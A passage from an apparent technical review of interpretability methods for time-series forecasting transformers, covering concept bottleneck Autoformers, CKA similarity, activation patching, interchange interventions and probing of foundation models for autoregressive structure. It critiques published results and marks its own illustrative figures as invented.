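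On electricity, the same-size network seems to do much worse than either bottleneck, but its error has a standard deviation of 0.165 across five random starts. Four runs at about 0.206 and one failed run at about 0.58 would produce this mean and spread. Van Sprang and colleagues also trained a second set of networks without a bottleneck, with an error of 0.202 and a standard deviation of 0.006. The feed-forward bottleneck's error is about 2% higher than that set's.

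The bottleneck's win over the original Autoformer in the ETT row is weak evidence. The same-size Autoformer has an error of 0.155 and the original has 0.255, a large improvement from one extra encoder layer. *Does Long-Term Series Forecasting Need Complex Attention and Extra Long Inputs?* (2023) also gives 0.255 for the original, and presents 0.186, from a new transformer called Periodformer, as the best result at this horizon. The same-size Autoformer easily beats that, so the gap more likely comes from some difference in the data or scaling than from the extra layer.

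Removing the free component had little effect. The feed-forward bottleneck's error on electricity was 0.206 without it and 0.207 with it. On exchange rates the error was 0.158 without it and 0.155 with it, and on ETT the two errors were the same to three decimals. Without the free component, the encoder has only two components, one trained to resemble the AR model and one trained to represent the hour of day, yet the network's error on electricity is less than half the AR model's. Hour of day may account for some of that difference. The rest must come from information in the two components beyond their concepts, or from the inputs that go directly to the decoder.

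### The traffic error and the AR errors

*Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers* (2026) reports a mean squared error of 0.393 on the traffic dataset for the feed-forward bottleneck with a free component, but this is probably a copying mistake. The detailed table gives the figure a standard deviation of 0.013, and the cell immediately to its left, for the attention bottleneck's mean absolute error, contains the same two numbers. Without the free component, the feed-forward bottleneck's mean squared error is 0.627, and every other Autoformer in the two tables scores between 0.613 and 0.642. A score of 0.393 would put this network level with Yıldırım's small PatchTST, a much stronger design. The free component has no comparable effect on any other dataset.

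The preprint contains the same number, so if it is a mistake, it has been there since 2024. The true value is probably a little above 0.6, which would make the bottleneck about as good as the original Autoformer instead of 36% better.

The AR model's own errors are harder to explain. Its error on weather is 0.006, about 45 times lower than that of any of the transformers. Van Sprang and colleagues took the AR model's strong results as a sign that these series contain many linear relationships. However, *Time Series Forecasting Through the Lens of Dynamics* (2025) reports a much higher error of 0.180 on weather at the same horizon for NLinear, a linear model that subtracts the latest value from the window, applies one linear layer and adds the value back. On exchange rates, the two models' errors are close, at 0.085 for NLinear and 0.082 for the AR model. On electricity, Toner and Darlow's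 linear model is far more accurate than the AR model.

The AR scores probably cover the whole horizon, not just the next step. Exchange rates behave much like a random walk, whose expected squared error grows in proportion to the horizon, so the average error over 96 days is about 48 times the error for one day. If the exchange-rate score covered only one day, it would be near 0.002. The electricity error of 0.497 is also much higher than one would expect from forecasting only one hour ahead.

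More likely, the AR scores cover one variable while the transformers' scores average over all of them. Errors for a single variable can be much lower. On ETT, *Does Long-Term Series Forecasting Need Complex Attention and Extra Long Inputs?* lists single-variable errors of 0.060 to 0.080 at this horizon, compared with Autoformer's 0.255 across all variables. A single variable can also be harder to forecast than the average, which might explain the poor electricity score. But the AR model's ETT score of 0.034 is little more than half the lowest of those single-variable errors, so this explanation may be incomplete.

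The 2026 article doesn't link to code or specify how many variables the AR scores cover. Until someone clarifies this, the weather and ETT rows are not evidence that a linear model beats the transformers. The exchange-rate row is more credible because NLinear's result is consistent with it. If the AR model forecasts only one variable, the similarity scores are also affected, because they compare a component that draws on every variable with a forecast of just one.

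### How closely the components match their concepts

Van Sprang and colleagues trained the feed-forward version on the electricity data with five values of α. The table lists the forecast errors and the CKA scores of the two trained components.

| α | Forecast MSE | First component and AR model | Second component and hour of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.199 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.207 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
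| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.199 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.177 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The network with α = 0 is the best baseline for judging the method because it has the same structure and differs only in its objective. Its first component has a CKA of 0.25 with the AR model, and the similarity term raises this to about 0.8 without reducing accuracy. At α = 1 the network is no longer trained to forecast, and its error is worse than that of always predicting the mean.

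The table also explains a discrepancy between the preprint and the 2026 article. For the AR component on electricity, the preprint reports a score of 0.61 and the article reports 0.80, although both give 0.3 as the general setting of α. All 45 scores in the article's figure are identical to those in the preprint's figure for α = 0.7, so the article almost certainly shows the α = 0.7 network, and the higher score comes from putting more weight on similarity rather than from a better method. The forecast error corresponding to the 0.80 score is 0.199, not the 0.207 in the main error table.

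An AR score of 0.80 is well above what a component could get from the time of day alone. The second component is nearly identical to the hour of day, and its CKA with the AR model is 0.34 on electricity. The ordinary Autoformer's best AR score is hardly higher than that. The hour-of-day score of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because the network receives the hour as an input and only has to pass it on.

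The attention version is much less convincing because training barely sets the AR head apart from the others. At α = 0.3, the head trained towards the AR model has a CKA of 0.58 with it, compared with 0.52 for the free head in the same layer and 0.50 to 0.55 for the three heads in the first layer, which have no concept term. The gap is larger in the feed-forward version at the same α, where the AR component has a CKA of 0.61 and the free component has 0.25.

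Neither version confines a concept to one place. In the feed-forward network at α = 0.7, components in the last encoder layer have CKA scores of 0.53 to 0.86 with the hour of day, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 at α = 0. This is unsurprising because that layer gets its input from the bottleneck.

The preprint also has similarity scores for the other five datasets, which the 2026 article leaves out. They are for α = 0.3.

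| Data | AR component, attention | AR component, feed-forward | Hour component, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Traffic | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Weather | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Illness | 0.00 | 0.01 | none |
| Exchange rates | 0.06 | 0.01 | none |
| ETT | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

In the preprint, the component trained to resemble the AR model does so on only two of the six datasets, electricity and traffic. For the AR concept, these results therefore only partly support the 2026 article's claim that it can "identify interpretable concepts in each of these transformers". The 0.96 on traffic may also partly reflect the daily rush hours, which the AR forecasts follow so closely that the hour-of-day component scores 0.60 against them.

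Hour of day can't work as a concept on two of the datasets. The illness data are weekly and the exchange rates are daily, so every row has the same hour, and the feature is zero after centring. The objective then has a term that training can't improve.

The failure on exchange rates and ETT probably comes from Autoformer's decomposition blocks. An AR forecast of an exchange rate mostly repeats the current level, but the encoder removes that level along with the trend after every block, so little of it remains for the AR component by the second layer. Scores from the attention version are consistent with this explanation. The first layer's heads process the input before any subtraction, and their CKA with the AR model is 0.85 on exchange rates and about 0.57 on ETT. The AR head in the bottleneck layer has a CKA of 0.06 on exchange rates and 0.00 on ETT.

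The same mechanism may explain why the AR score on electricity stops rising at about 0.8, even at α = 1. It does not explain the results on weather or illness, where the first layer's heads don't resemble the AR model either. An ordinary transformer has no decomposition blocks, so training one with the same bottleneck on exchange rates would test this mechanism directly. Van Sprang and colleagues report that an ordinary transformer gave results similar to Autoformer's, but their 2026 article doesn't include the ordinary transformer's similarity scores.

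A researcher using this method should therefore check that the chosen layer can still access the information the concept depends on, for example by training a probe to predict the AR forecast from that layer's input. If the probe fails, a low CKA score after training more likely reflects the bottleneck's location than an inability of transformers to represent an AR model.

### Turning a component into a forecast

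CKA gives one number per component, which doesn't show what the component contributes to a forecast. Van Sprang and colleagues therefore use DecoderLens, which Langedijk and others introduced in 2023. It feeds the output of an intermediate encoder layer to the decoder in place of the last layer's output, and treats the result as the intermediate layer's forecast.

To isolate the AR component, they run the network up to the bottleneck and set the other two components to zero, which is close to their mean. They then normalise the layer's output and pass it to the decoder. The same procedure gives a forecast for each of the other components and for the whole layer.

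In plots for the feed-forward version on the electricity data, the AR component produces a smooth forecast with the right daily rhythm, much like the AR model's own. The hour-of-day component produces a regular daily cycle, and the free component adds faster variations, such as a low second peak within the day. When only the free component is kept but its output also passes through the last encoder layer, the final forecast still contains many fast variations.

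These plots suggest that the three components play sensibly different roles in the forecast, but they don't prove it. The decoder receives recent values and future timestamps directly, so it might produce a plausible daily cycle even with all three components set to zero. Plotting that case would show how much each component adds. During training, the decoder received the output of the last encoder layer, never a single component from the middle of the network, so some features of the plots may come from this change of input. And because the decoder is nonlinear, the three separate forecasts need not add up to the full one.

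Correlating the AR component's decoded forecast with the AR model's forecast across the whole test set would be more informative than a few plots, after subtracting the all-zero forecast from the component's forecast and the average daily cycle from both. This would also address the main weakness of CKA for this purpose, which is that a component can contain the AR forecast in a form that the decoder does not use.

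### Later bottlenecks for time series

Van Sprang and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that someone has to choose the concepts before training and supply values for them. Later bottleneck models for time series differ mostly in where their concepts come from.

Ma, Gao and Tran (2025) still choose the concepts in advance. Their forecaster, as van Sprang and colleagues describe it, has a bottleneck with a small set of physically motivated concepts. An engineer can recognise physical concepts, but they suit only systems that people already understand to some degree, whereas an AR model can be fitted to any series.

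In *When, How Long and How Much?* (2025), Forest, Wei and Fink train a network that learns its own concepts by learning masks that select parts of the input and then aggregating what they select. As the title suggests, a user can then see when something relevant happened, how long it lasted and how much it amounted to. The task is regression, so the network predicts a quantity from a series rather than forecasting the series itself. Forest and colleagues object that earlier concept bottlenecks need supervision for the concepts, and that additive models treat each variable separately and have difficulty capturing interactions. The objection to additive models also applies to an AR surrogate that uses only a variable's own past.

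ConceptTime reverses the roles of forecaster and concept. Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, use a neural forecaster to define the concepts, and the network they want to make interpretable is a classifier. The forecaster is a small transformer that predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next value. After training, its weights stay fixed. For one variable, the surprise at an actual value *x* is

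*s* = ½ (ln σ² + (*x* − μ)² / σ²)

If the forecaster predicts 10 with a standard deviation of 1 and the actual value is 13, the surprise is 4.5. With a standard deviation of 3, the same error gives a surprise of only 1.6, because the forecast was less certain.

The method cuts each series into segments of 8 to 40 steps, with boundaries where surprise is high. It summarises each segment by what the forecaster expected, the pattern of its errors and how surprise changed over the segment. A clustering algorithm then groups the summaries into 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a small classifier takes only the sequence of concepts as input. Two flat stretches can therefore belong to different concepts if one follows a quiet period and the other follows a spike.

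On a dataset of human activities recorded by wearable sensors, Abeywickrama and colleagues compared concepts based on the forecaster's predicted means and variances with concepts based on the raw shape of each segment. With the same segments and number of concepts, a classifier was 87.7% accurate using the prediction-based concepts and 42.7% accurate using the shape-based ones. The forecaster's predictions evidently contain a lot of information about the activities. But this comparison doesn't explain how the forecaster computes those predictions, which an AR surrogate is meant to do.

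ConceptTime also needs no human labels for its concepts, but someone has to examine the clusters afterwards to name them. De Felice and colleagues want explanations to match how people reason about the phenomenon. By that standard, physical concepts like those of Ma and colleagues are the most promising of these designs. A cluster of similarly surprising segments meets the standard only if an expert can recognise what the segments have in common.

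## Testing by intervention whether the network uses the matched part

In van Sprang and colleagues' feed-forward network, one component reaches a CKA of 0.80 with the AR model, but that score doesn't show whether the forecast depends on the component. CKA compares two tables of numbers, and the score would be the same if the next layer multiplied the component by zero. Probes have the same limitation. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a small network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. To find out whether a network uses a component, a researcher has to change the component and see what happens to the forecast.

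### Activation patching

Activation patching does this with three runs of the same network. The first run uses a clean input, and the researcher stores the activations of the component of interest. The second uses a corrupted version of the input, which makes the forecast worse. The third repeats the corrupted run but replaces that one component's activations with the stored clean ones, and the later layers continue from there. For a component *c*,

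effect(*c*) = MSE(corrupted) − MSE(patched at *c*)

Suppose the error is 0.25 on the clean input, 0.65 on the corrupted one and 0.30 after patching. The effect is 0.35, so the component's clean activations repair 88% of the damage. (The method has several names. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) lists causal tracing and interchange intervention as synonyms.)

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, applied the method to PatchTST. They corrupted each 336-step window by cutting it into 21 chunks and shuffling them. On one of the hourly ETT datasets, shuffling raised the MSE by 0.637. Restoring the first layer's attention output recovered only 0.007 of this, while restoring its feed-forward output recovered 0.202. Kim and Kim warn that the comparison favours the feed-forward block, because its restored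 output was computed from clean attention output and so includes the attention's contribution.

A successful repair shows that the component's clean activations are enough to improve the forecast. It doesn't show that the component is necessary, since restoring a different one might work equally well. The reverse experiment tests whether it is necessary by inserting the component's corrupted activations into the clean run and measuring how much worse the forecast gets.

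### The timestamp experiment

Van Sprang and colleagues used activation patching on their bottleneck Autoformers for the electricity data. They shifted the timestamps by up to 23 hours and left the consumption values unchanged. They then compared the forecasts before and after replacing the hour-of-day component's activations with those from a run on the correct timestamps. The AR component and the free component kept their activations from the shifted run.

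In the 2024 preprint, van Sprang and colleagues found that the repair reduced the error at every shift in the feed-forward version of the bottleneck, bringing it close to the error on unshifted data. But in the attention version, the repair made the forecasts worse at small shifts.

The hour-of-day component failed the intervention test in the attention version but passed it in the feed-forward version, the opposite of what we would expect from the CKA scores. At α = 0.3, its CKA with the hour of day was 0.99 in the attention version and only 0.77 in the feed-forward version.

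Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that the attention heads may represent time in a more complex way. The other two heads may also carry timestamp information. If so, after a one-hour shift, all three heads in the unrepaired network encode the same slightly wrong time, which probably reduces accuracy only slightly. The repair makes one head encode a different time from the other two, a combination that never occurred in training.

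Restoring the heads in different combinations would test this explanation. Because the bottleneck has no residual connection around it, restoring all three heads reproduces the encoder's clean output exactly. Any remaining error would have to come from shifted timestamps that the decoder receives directly. If restoring two heads removes much more of the error than restoring one, the timestamp information is spread across them.

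The 2026 article plots both versions but discusses only the feed-forward one, and its caption describes the recovery as almost perfect without making an exception for the attention version. Neither the preprint nor the article lists the error values plotted in the curves, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage remained.

The intervention has little use as a practical repair and is more useful as a test of what the component does. The preprint presents it as a way to avoid retraining after a shift in the data, but notes that the user must know the shift. The method also needs a run on the correct timestamps, and anyone who has those can avoid retraining by giving them to the network directly.

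### Does the network use the hour of day only in the bottleneck?

Van Sprang and colleagues (2026) intervened only in the bottleneck, and from this they conclude that their networks use the hour of day there and not in other encoder layers. Their similarity scores for the feed-forward version make this doubtful. The components of the other two encoder layers also resemble the hour of day to some degree, especially those of the last layer, and the free component in the bottleneck has a CKA of 0.45 with the hour of day.

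The last layer receives its input from the bottleneck, so repairing the bottleneck also repairs the last layer, and the forecast would recover whether or not the last layer uses the hour of day. The first layer must carry some information about the hour, since the timestamps enter the encoder there and the bottleneck has no other source for them.

The free component is better evidence for van Sprang and colleagues' conclusion. The forecast recovered almost fully even though this component kept its activations from the shifted run, so any information it takes from the timestamps seems to matter little. Its resemblance to the hour of day may come instead from the consumption values, which follow people's daily routines and which the experiment did not shift.

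The decoder is harder to rule out. It receives the future timestamps directly, and van Sprang and colleagues describe shifting only the input timestamps. If the future timestamps stayed correct, the decoder had the right hours in every run, so the experiment could not show whether it used them.

The results support the narrower claim that, within the encoder of the feed-forward version, the input timestamps affect the forecast mostly through the hour-of-day component. The claim would be stronger if inserting that component's shifted activations into an otherwise clean run worsened the forecast about as much as shifting all the input timestamps. It would also be stronger if restoring the free component, as a control, brought no improvement.

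### Matching the parts of a simple model

None of the three versions of van Sprang and colleagues' paper patches the AR component. The 2025 version extends the bottleneck to other architectures, but its intervention also concerns time. Nobody appears to have published a swap of the AR component since then. The evidence that the network uses this component is therefore limited to similarity scores and plots made with the other components set to zero, and is much weaker than the evidence for the hour of day.

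The hour of day is easier to test than the AR component because it has its own input. A researcher can shift the timestamps and keep the values fixed, but can't change the AR forecast without changing the values, which also feed every other component. A test of the AR component needs a prediction of what should happen when only that component changes.

Interchange interventions provide such predictions. Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain these interventions with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. They want to know whether the network first computes *x* + *y* at some location and then adds *z*. The simple model for this hypothesis has an intermediate variable, *S* = *x* + *y*, and outputs *S* + *z*.

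On the input (1, 2, 3), both the network and the simple model give 6. The researcher takes *S*, the sum *x* + *y*, from a second input, (4, 5, 6), and inserts it into the first calculation, so the simple model gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If swapping the matching activations makes the network give 12 too, the location behaves like *x* + *y*. If the network still gives 6, its output doesn't depend on that location for this pair of inputs. If it gives 15, the location probably holds the full sum, including *z*. This interchange intervention tests the network against a specific predicted output, whereas a repair experiment shows only whether the forecast improves.

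If the outputs match for every pair of inputs and every intermediate variable, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that changing a part of one has the same effect as changing the matching part of the other. Real networks rarely match the simple model on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this share to measure faithfulness.

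A network can give the right output for every input and still fail some of the swaps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a tiny example that computes "A and B". With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two internal numbers are

*h*₁ = 0.45*A* + 0.05*B*

*h*₂ = 0.05*A* + 0.5*B*

and the network outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1. If A and B are both true, the sum is 1.05. For the other three inputs it is at most 0.55, so the network is always right.

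The hypothesis is that *h*₁ stands for A and *h*₂ for B. One swap combines *h*₁ from an input where only A is true (0.45) with *h*₂ from an input where only B is true (0.5). With both A and B true, the simple model outputs "true", but the network outputs "false" because its sum is only 0.95. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an accuracy of 81.25%. Each internal number includes a small contribution from the other input, without which the sum doesn't exceed 1.

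Geiger, Wu and colleagues then trained the network so that its output after a swap matched the simple model's. After one training step, all 32 swaps succeeded. On larger tasks with images and language, this method did better than training the representation to predict the variable. An AR bottleneck could use the same objective in place of CKA, so that training rewards the network for using the AR forecast as well as storing it.

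### A proposed test of the AR component

The following test is a proposal, and the network results in it are invented. The test uses a base window and a source window whose AR forecasts differ by a known amount. The network runs on both windows, then runs on the base window again with the AR component's activations replaced by those from the source window. If the network adds the AR forecast to the contributions of its other parts, its forecast for the base window should change by the difference between the two AR forecasts.

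The AR(2) model with weights 0.6 and 0.3 forecasts 9.0 for a base window that ends in 10 and 10. Suppose the network forecasts 9.4 because its other components add 0.4. The table lists three source windows. Its fourth column gives the expected change if the component holds only the latest value, which the network multiplies by 0.6.

| Last two values of the source window | AR forecast | Change predicted by the AR model | Change predicted by the latest value alone | Change in the network's forecast (invented) |
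|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10 | 12.0 | +3.0 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 10, 15 | 12.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| 20, 5 | 9.0 | 0 | −3.0 | +0.1 |

The first and third source windows can separate the two explanations. The first has the same latest value as the base window but a different AR forecast, and the third has the same AR forecast but a different latest value. The invented network follows the AR model in both cases. The second source window can't separate the explanations, because both predict a rise of 3.0.

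Forecasts are continuous, so the share of exact matches would be close to zero even for a good surrogate. A regression of the observed changes on the predicted ones is more informative. For these three swaps, a line through the origin has a slope of 0.82, so the network's forecast moves by 0.82 for every unit of change in the AR forecast. A slope near zero would suggest that the network doesn't use the component. If the slope were clearly above zero but the points were widely scattered, that would suggest that the network uses the component for something other than the AR forecast.

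A slope below 1 isn't necessarily a failure. The decoder still receives the base window's recent values directly, which may limit how far the forecast moves. Autoformer's encoder also removes the trend, so a change in the overall level may not reach the forecast. It would be better to choose pairs whose AR forecasts differ in the shape of the daily cycle, and to make the comparison separately for each of the 96 forecast hours.

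The windows should come from real test data and share the same hour and weekday, so that the inserted activations fit the activations around them. Two controls would help. The first swaps the free component between the same pairs of windows, and the second swaps the corresponding slice in the network trained with α = 0. If the forecasts follow the AR prediction just as well in these controls, training the component to resemble the AR model has not given it a special role.

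Swapping the whole component also transfers anything else it contains, and with a CKA of 0.80 it may contain more than the AR forecast. Swaps between pairs with equal AR forecasts, like the third row, measure how much that other content matters. One can instead swap only the direction that a probe identifies with the AR forecast. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) compared such swaps with full swaps in language models, using a direction associated with time horizons. The single direction often accounted for less of the full effect closer to the output, though not in every model, and in Llama-3.1-8B the chosen direction had almost no effect. The network may therefore not use the direction that the probe finds. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses this by using the swaps themselves to find the directions.

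### Zeros, unfamiliar activations and backup paths

A simpler test is to set the AR component to zero and see whether the forecasts get worse. This measures how much the trained network depends on the component, which can be far more than forecasting requires. The later layers learned to work with the component's usual output, so they may fail on zeros for reasons unrelated to the AR forecast. Kim and Kim found that setting PatchTST's attention outputs to zero in every layer raised its average MSE over eight datasets by 14.4%. When they trained the network without attention from the start, its MSE was only 2.0% above that of the full network. On the weather data, the two increases were 34.8% and 4.3%.

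*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) describes two alternatives to setting a component's activation to zero: replacing it with its average over many inputs, or swapping in its activation on another, suitably chosen input. An average can also be unnatural. If a component stores the hour as a number from 0 to 23, its average corresponds to 11:30 at every time step. Swaps may be preferable because the network did produce those activations on a real input.

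Swaps have the same problem in a milder form, because activations that are normal separately can be unfamiliar in combination. In the "A and B" example, no real input gives internal numbers of 0.45 and 0.5 together. In one case, on the electricity data, Kim and Kim found that putting the third layer's clean feed-forward output into a corrupted run raised the MSE by 0.020. They attribute this to the surrounding activations, which had already passed through two layers of corrupted processing. A failed swap of the AR component could have the same cause, so it would be weaker evidence than a successful one.

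Removing a component may change little, even if the network uses it, when another part carries the same information. Kim and Kim observed this inside PatchTST. They used probes to read properties such as how strongly the values vary within a short stretch of the series. After they set attention to zero, without retraining, the probes could read these properties about as well as before because the feed-forward block compensated. The forecasts still got worse, so the feed-forward block did not replace everything attention had contributed.

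In the bottleneck Autoformer, the decoder's direct access to recent values could serve as a backup for the AR component. A researcher can test this by swapping the two separately and then together. Suppose the AR model predicts a change of 3.0. If swapping the AR component alone changes the forecast by 0.1, swapping the decoder's recent values alone changes it by 0.2, and swapping both changes it by 2.8, each path can largely replace the other. A researcher who tried only the first swap would wrongly conclude that the network barely uses the AR forecast.

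## Looking for autoregressive structure in forecasters already trained

Van Sprang and colleagues trained their Autoformers to contain an AR forecast. Most forecasters had no such training, so researchers have to search them for autoregressive structure without knowing where it is or whether it exists. They usually start by generating thousands of synthetic series from AR(1) processes, each with its own known weight. They run the series through the frozen forecaster and store the activations of every layer. For each layer, they train a linear probe to predict the weight from the activations, then test it on new series to measure how well the weight can be recovered from that layer.

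### Recovering the weight rather than the forecast

The AR weight is a harder target than the AR forecast. The forecast is a weighted sum of past values, so a linear probe finds it even in the raw input, whereas the weight is a property of the whole series. For a series with a mean of zero, least squares estimates it by dividing the sum of the products of neighbouring values by the sum of the squares:

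*ŵ* = Σ *x*ₜ*x*ₜ₊₁ / Σ *x*ₜ²

No weighted sum of the raw values can recover the AR weight. Turning a series upside down leaves its AR weight the same but reverses the sign of any weighted sum. With symmetric shocks, a series and its mirror image are equally likely, so a linear probe's estimates average to the same constant for every AR weight, and their correlation with the true weight is zero. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Dynamical Parameters* by training linear probes on the raw window. The probes scored 1.00 for the slope of a straight-line trend, which is a weighted sum of the values, and 0.00 for the AR(1) weight.

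If a linear probe can recover the weight from a layer, that layer must therefore have multiplied values together or done something equivalent. This doesn't show that the network learned to do so, because attention multiplies queries by keys and a feed-forward block transforms its inputs nonlinearly even when all the parameters are random. So an untrained copy of the network is the right baseline here too.

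### Seven concepts in Chronos and MOMENT

In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) used this design on MOMENT and Chronos. Chronos is a foundation model that converts each value of a series into one of a fixed set of tokens, as a language model does with words. They generated series for seven concepts: AR(1), a level shift, a random walk, a sum of sine waves, a sine wave with a stretched and squeezed time axis, a linear trend and a change in variance. For each layer, they condensed the activations into one vector per series and trained a linear probe to predict the concept's parameter, such as the AR weight or the slope of the trend.

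The AR(1) weight was among the easiest parameters to recover, along with trend slopes and level shifts. For most concepts, the probe's error stopped falling after about the second layer. Changes in variance became easier to recover in deeper layers, while the frequencies of the sine waves and the stretched time axis were hard to recover at every layer. Chronos gave lower errors than MOMENT on every concept. The ranking of concepts is less reliable than the ranking of models because the score is the squared error in each parameter's own units. A stable AR(1) weight lies between −1 and 1, whereas a level shift could occur anywhere in the window, so comparing their errors requires putting both on the same scale.

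Pandey and colleagues also combined concepts, for example by adding a trend to an AR(1) series, but their abstract and results section seem inconsistent. According to the abstract, the probes do worse on combined series because the concepts interfere with each other. In the results section, they report strong compositional structure, meaning that the vector for a combined series is close to the sum of the vectors for its two parts, with cosine similarities near 1 in most layers. The main exception is a sum of sine waves combined with a level shift.

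These are different measurements, and both can be correct. If the combined vector is exactly the sum of the other two, a probe for the AR weight gives its reading for the AR part plus its reading for the trend part. For example, if the AR series alone gives the correct reading of 0.6 and the trend's vector adds 0.3, the probe reads 0.9. This interference would disappear only if the trend's vector had no component in the direction that the AR probe uses.

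The cosine similarities are also weaker evidence than they look, because activations in a network often share a large component regardless of the input. If every vector is the sum of the same component of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, with the individual parts at right angles to the shared component and to each other, the sum of any two vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with any third. Subtracting the average vector before the comparison would remove this effect.

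### Recovery and response in nine forecasters

The AR weight can be recoverable from a forecaster that does not use it to forecast. Yang and colleagues measured both recoverability and use in nine foundation models with 0.8 million to 453 million parameters. They generated series from thirteen laws, such as trends, oscillations and autoregressive processes. Their main comparison covers seven one-parameter laws, giving 63 model-law pairs.

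Two of these laws are autoregressive. Mean reversion is an AR(1) process with weights from 0.02 to 0.98, observed with measurement noise. In seasonal autoregression, each value depends on the value one full period earlier. Most of the models received 256 past values and forecast the next 16.

No estimator can recover the weight exactly from 256 noisy values, so Yang and colleagues compared each probe with an informed reference. The reference is given the law that produced the series and details such as the noise level, and it computes the best estimate of the parameter from the history. For mean reversion, its estimates correlate at 0.975 with the true weights. The recovery score is the probe's correlation divided by the reference's. The median score over the 63 combinations was 0.982, and the score exceeded 0.95 in 42 of them.

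To measure the forecast response, Yang and colleagues generated pairs of histories with the same random shocks but slightly different parameters. Any difference between the two histories then comes from the parameters, and the law determines how the forecasts should differ. In the following example, one history has a weight of 0.80 and ends at 5, and the other has a weight of 0.85 and ends at 5.3. The example has no measurement noise, and the network's figures are invented.

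| Steps ahead | AR forecast, weight 0.80 | AR forecast, weight 0.85 | Expected change | Network's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 | 4.505 | 0.505 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3.200 | 3.829 | 0.629 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 2.560 | 3.255 | 0.695 | 0.49 |

The method subtracts the average from each column of changes, leaving only their shape over the horizon, and then regresses the network's change on the expected one. The slope here is 0.48. It would be 0.73 without the subtraction, because this network gets the overall rise mostly right but its shape mostly wrong. Yang and colleagues then divide the slope by the informed reference's slope on the same pairs, so a score of 1 means the network responds as strongly as the reference.

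The median response was 0.46, and only 15 of the 63 combinations came within 20% of the reference. Of the 42 combinations with a recovery score above 0.95, 20 had a response below 0.5, and in five of those the forecast moved in the wrong direction. The clearest failures were on linear trends, where three models made their forecasts less steep when the input became steeper, although a probe could recover the slope from their activations almost perfectly.

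Subtracting the average accounts for much of this gap. In a version of the score that gives more weight to pairs with large expected changes, the median response is 0.42 with the subtraction and 0.84 without it. The forecasters therefore tend to move to about the right level but get the path wrong. The median error in the path's shape was 1.06 times the size of the expected change, slightly worse than the score of 1 that a forecaster would get by not responding at all.

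### The autoregressive laws

On mean reversion, the gap between recovery and response is much smaller than the overall figures suggest.

| Forecaster | Mean reversion: recovery | Mean reversion: response | Seasonal: recovery | Seasonal: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Toto | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
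| Moirai | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| Sundial | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Time-MoE | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| TTM-R2 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Timer-XL | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.23 |

Seven of the nine forecasters respond to a change in the AR(1) weight at 74% to 85% of the reference's strength. Moirai's results justify measuring both recovery and response. Its recovery score is almost as high as the best, so a researcher who only trained probes would have grouped it with TimesFM 3, but its forecasts respond less than a third as much as those of most other models.

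The reference's slope on mean reversion is only 0.76, because it can't estimate the weight precisely from a noisy history either. Chronos-2's score of 0.79 therefore corresponds to about 60% of the change the true weights imply.

Seasonal autoregression is harder on both counts. To recover its weight, a network has to compare values a whole period apart, and a typical model did not reach 95% of its best recovery score until a quarter of the way through its layers. For mean reversion, the second layer was usually enough. A small nonlinear probe raised the seasonal recovery scores by a median of 0.029, so the linear probes had missed little. The forecasters also mostly failed to carry the seasonal pattern forward at its proper size. When Yang and colleagues compared ordinary forecasts with the reference's forecasts for the same histories, without using pairs, the slopes ranged from −0.04 to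 0.36 for seasonal autoregression and from 0.59 to 1.26 for mean reversion.

The study also includes an AR(2) process, which it calls "linear state space". Its weights are 2*r* cos θ on the latest value and −*r*² on the one before. This is the rule for a sine wave, with a factor *r* that makes it fade. The angle θ, which sets the length of the cycle, was easy to recover, with scores of 0.91 to 0.99, compared with 0.61 to 0.91 for *r*. Yet six of the nine forecasters responded more strongly to *r* (0.85 to 1.02) than to θ (0.70 to 0.83). The parameter that is easier to read from the activations is not necessarily the one the forecast follows more closely.

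Poor forecasting explains part of the weak responses. Across all seven laws, 49 combinations forecast better than a simple baseline. Including only these raises the median response from 0.42 to 0.64 on the score that favours large changes, though five of the 49 still responded in the wrong direction.

The opposite mismatch, a strong response with poor recovery, occurred once, in TimesFM 3. The model responded to changes in a trend's slope almost exactly as it should (1.01), but the probe's recovery score was only 0.37. TimesFM 3 fits a straight line to strongly trending inputs, removes it before the transformer, and adds its continuation back at the end, so the slope bypasses the probed layers. When Yang and colleagues switched this step off, recovery rose to 0.998 or more. A probe may therefore fail because it was applied to the wrong part of the model, much as a probe in Autoformer's encoder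 would miss whatever passes directly to the decoder.

### Editing the activations

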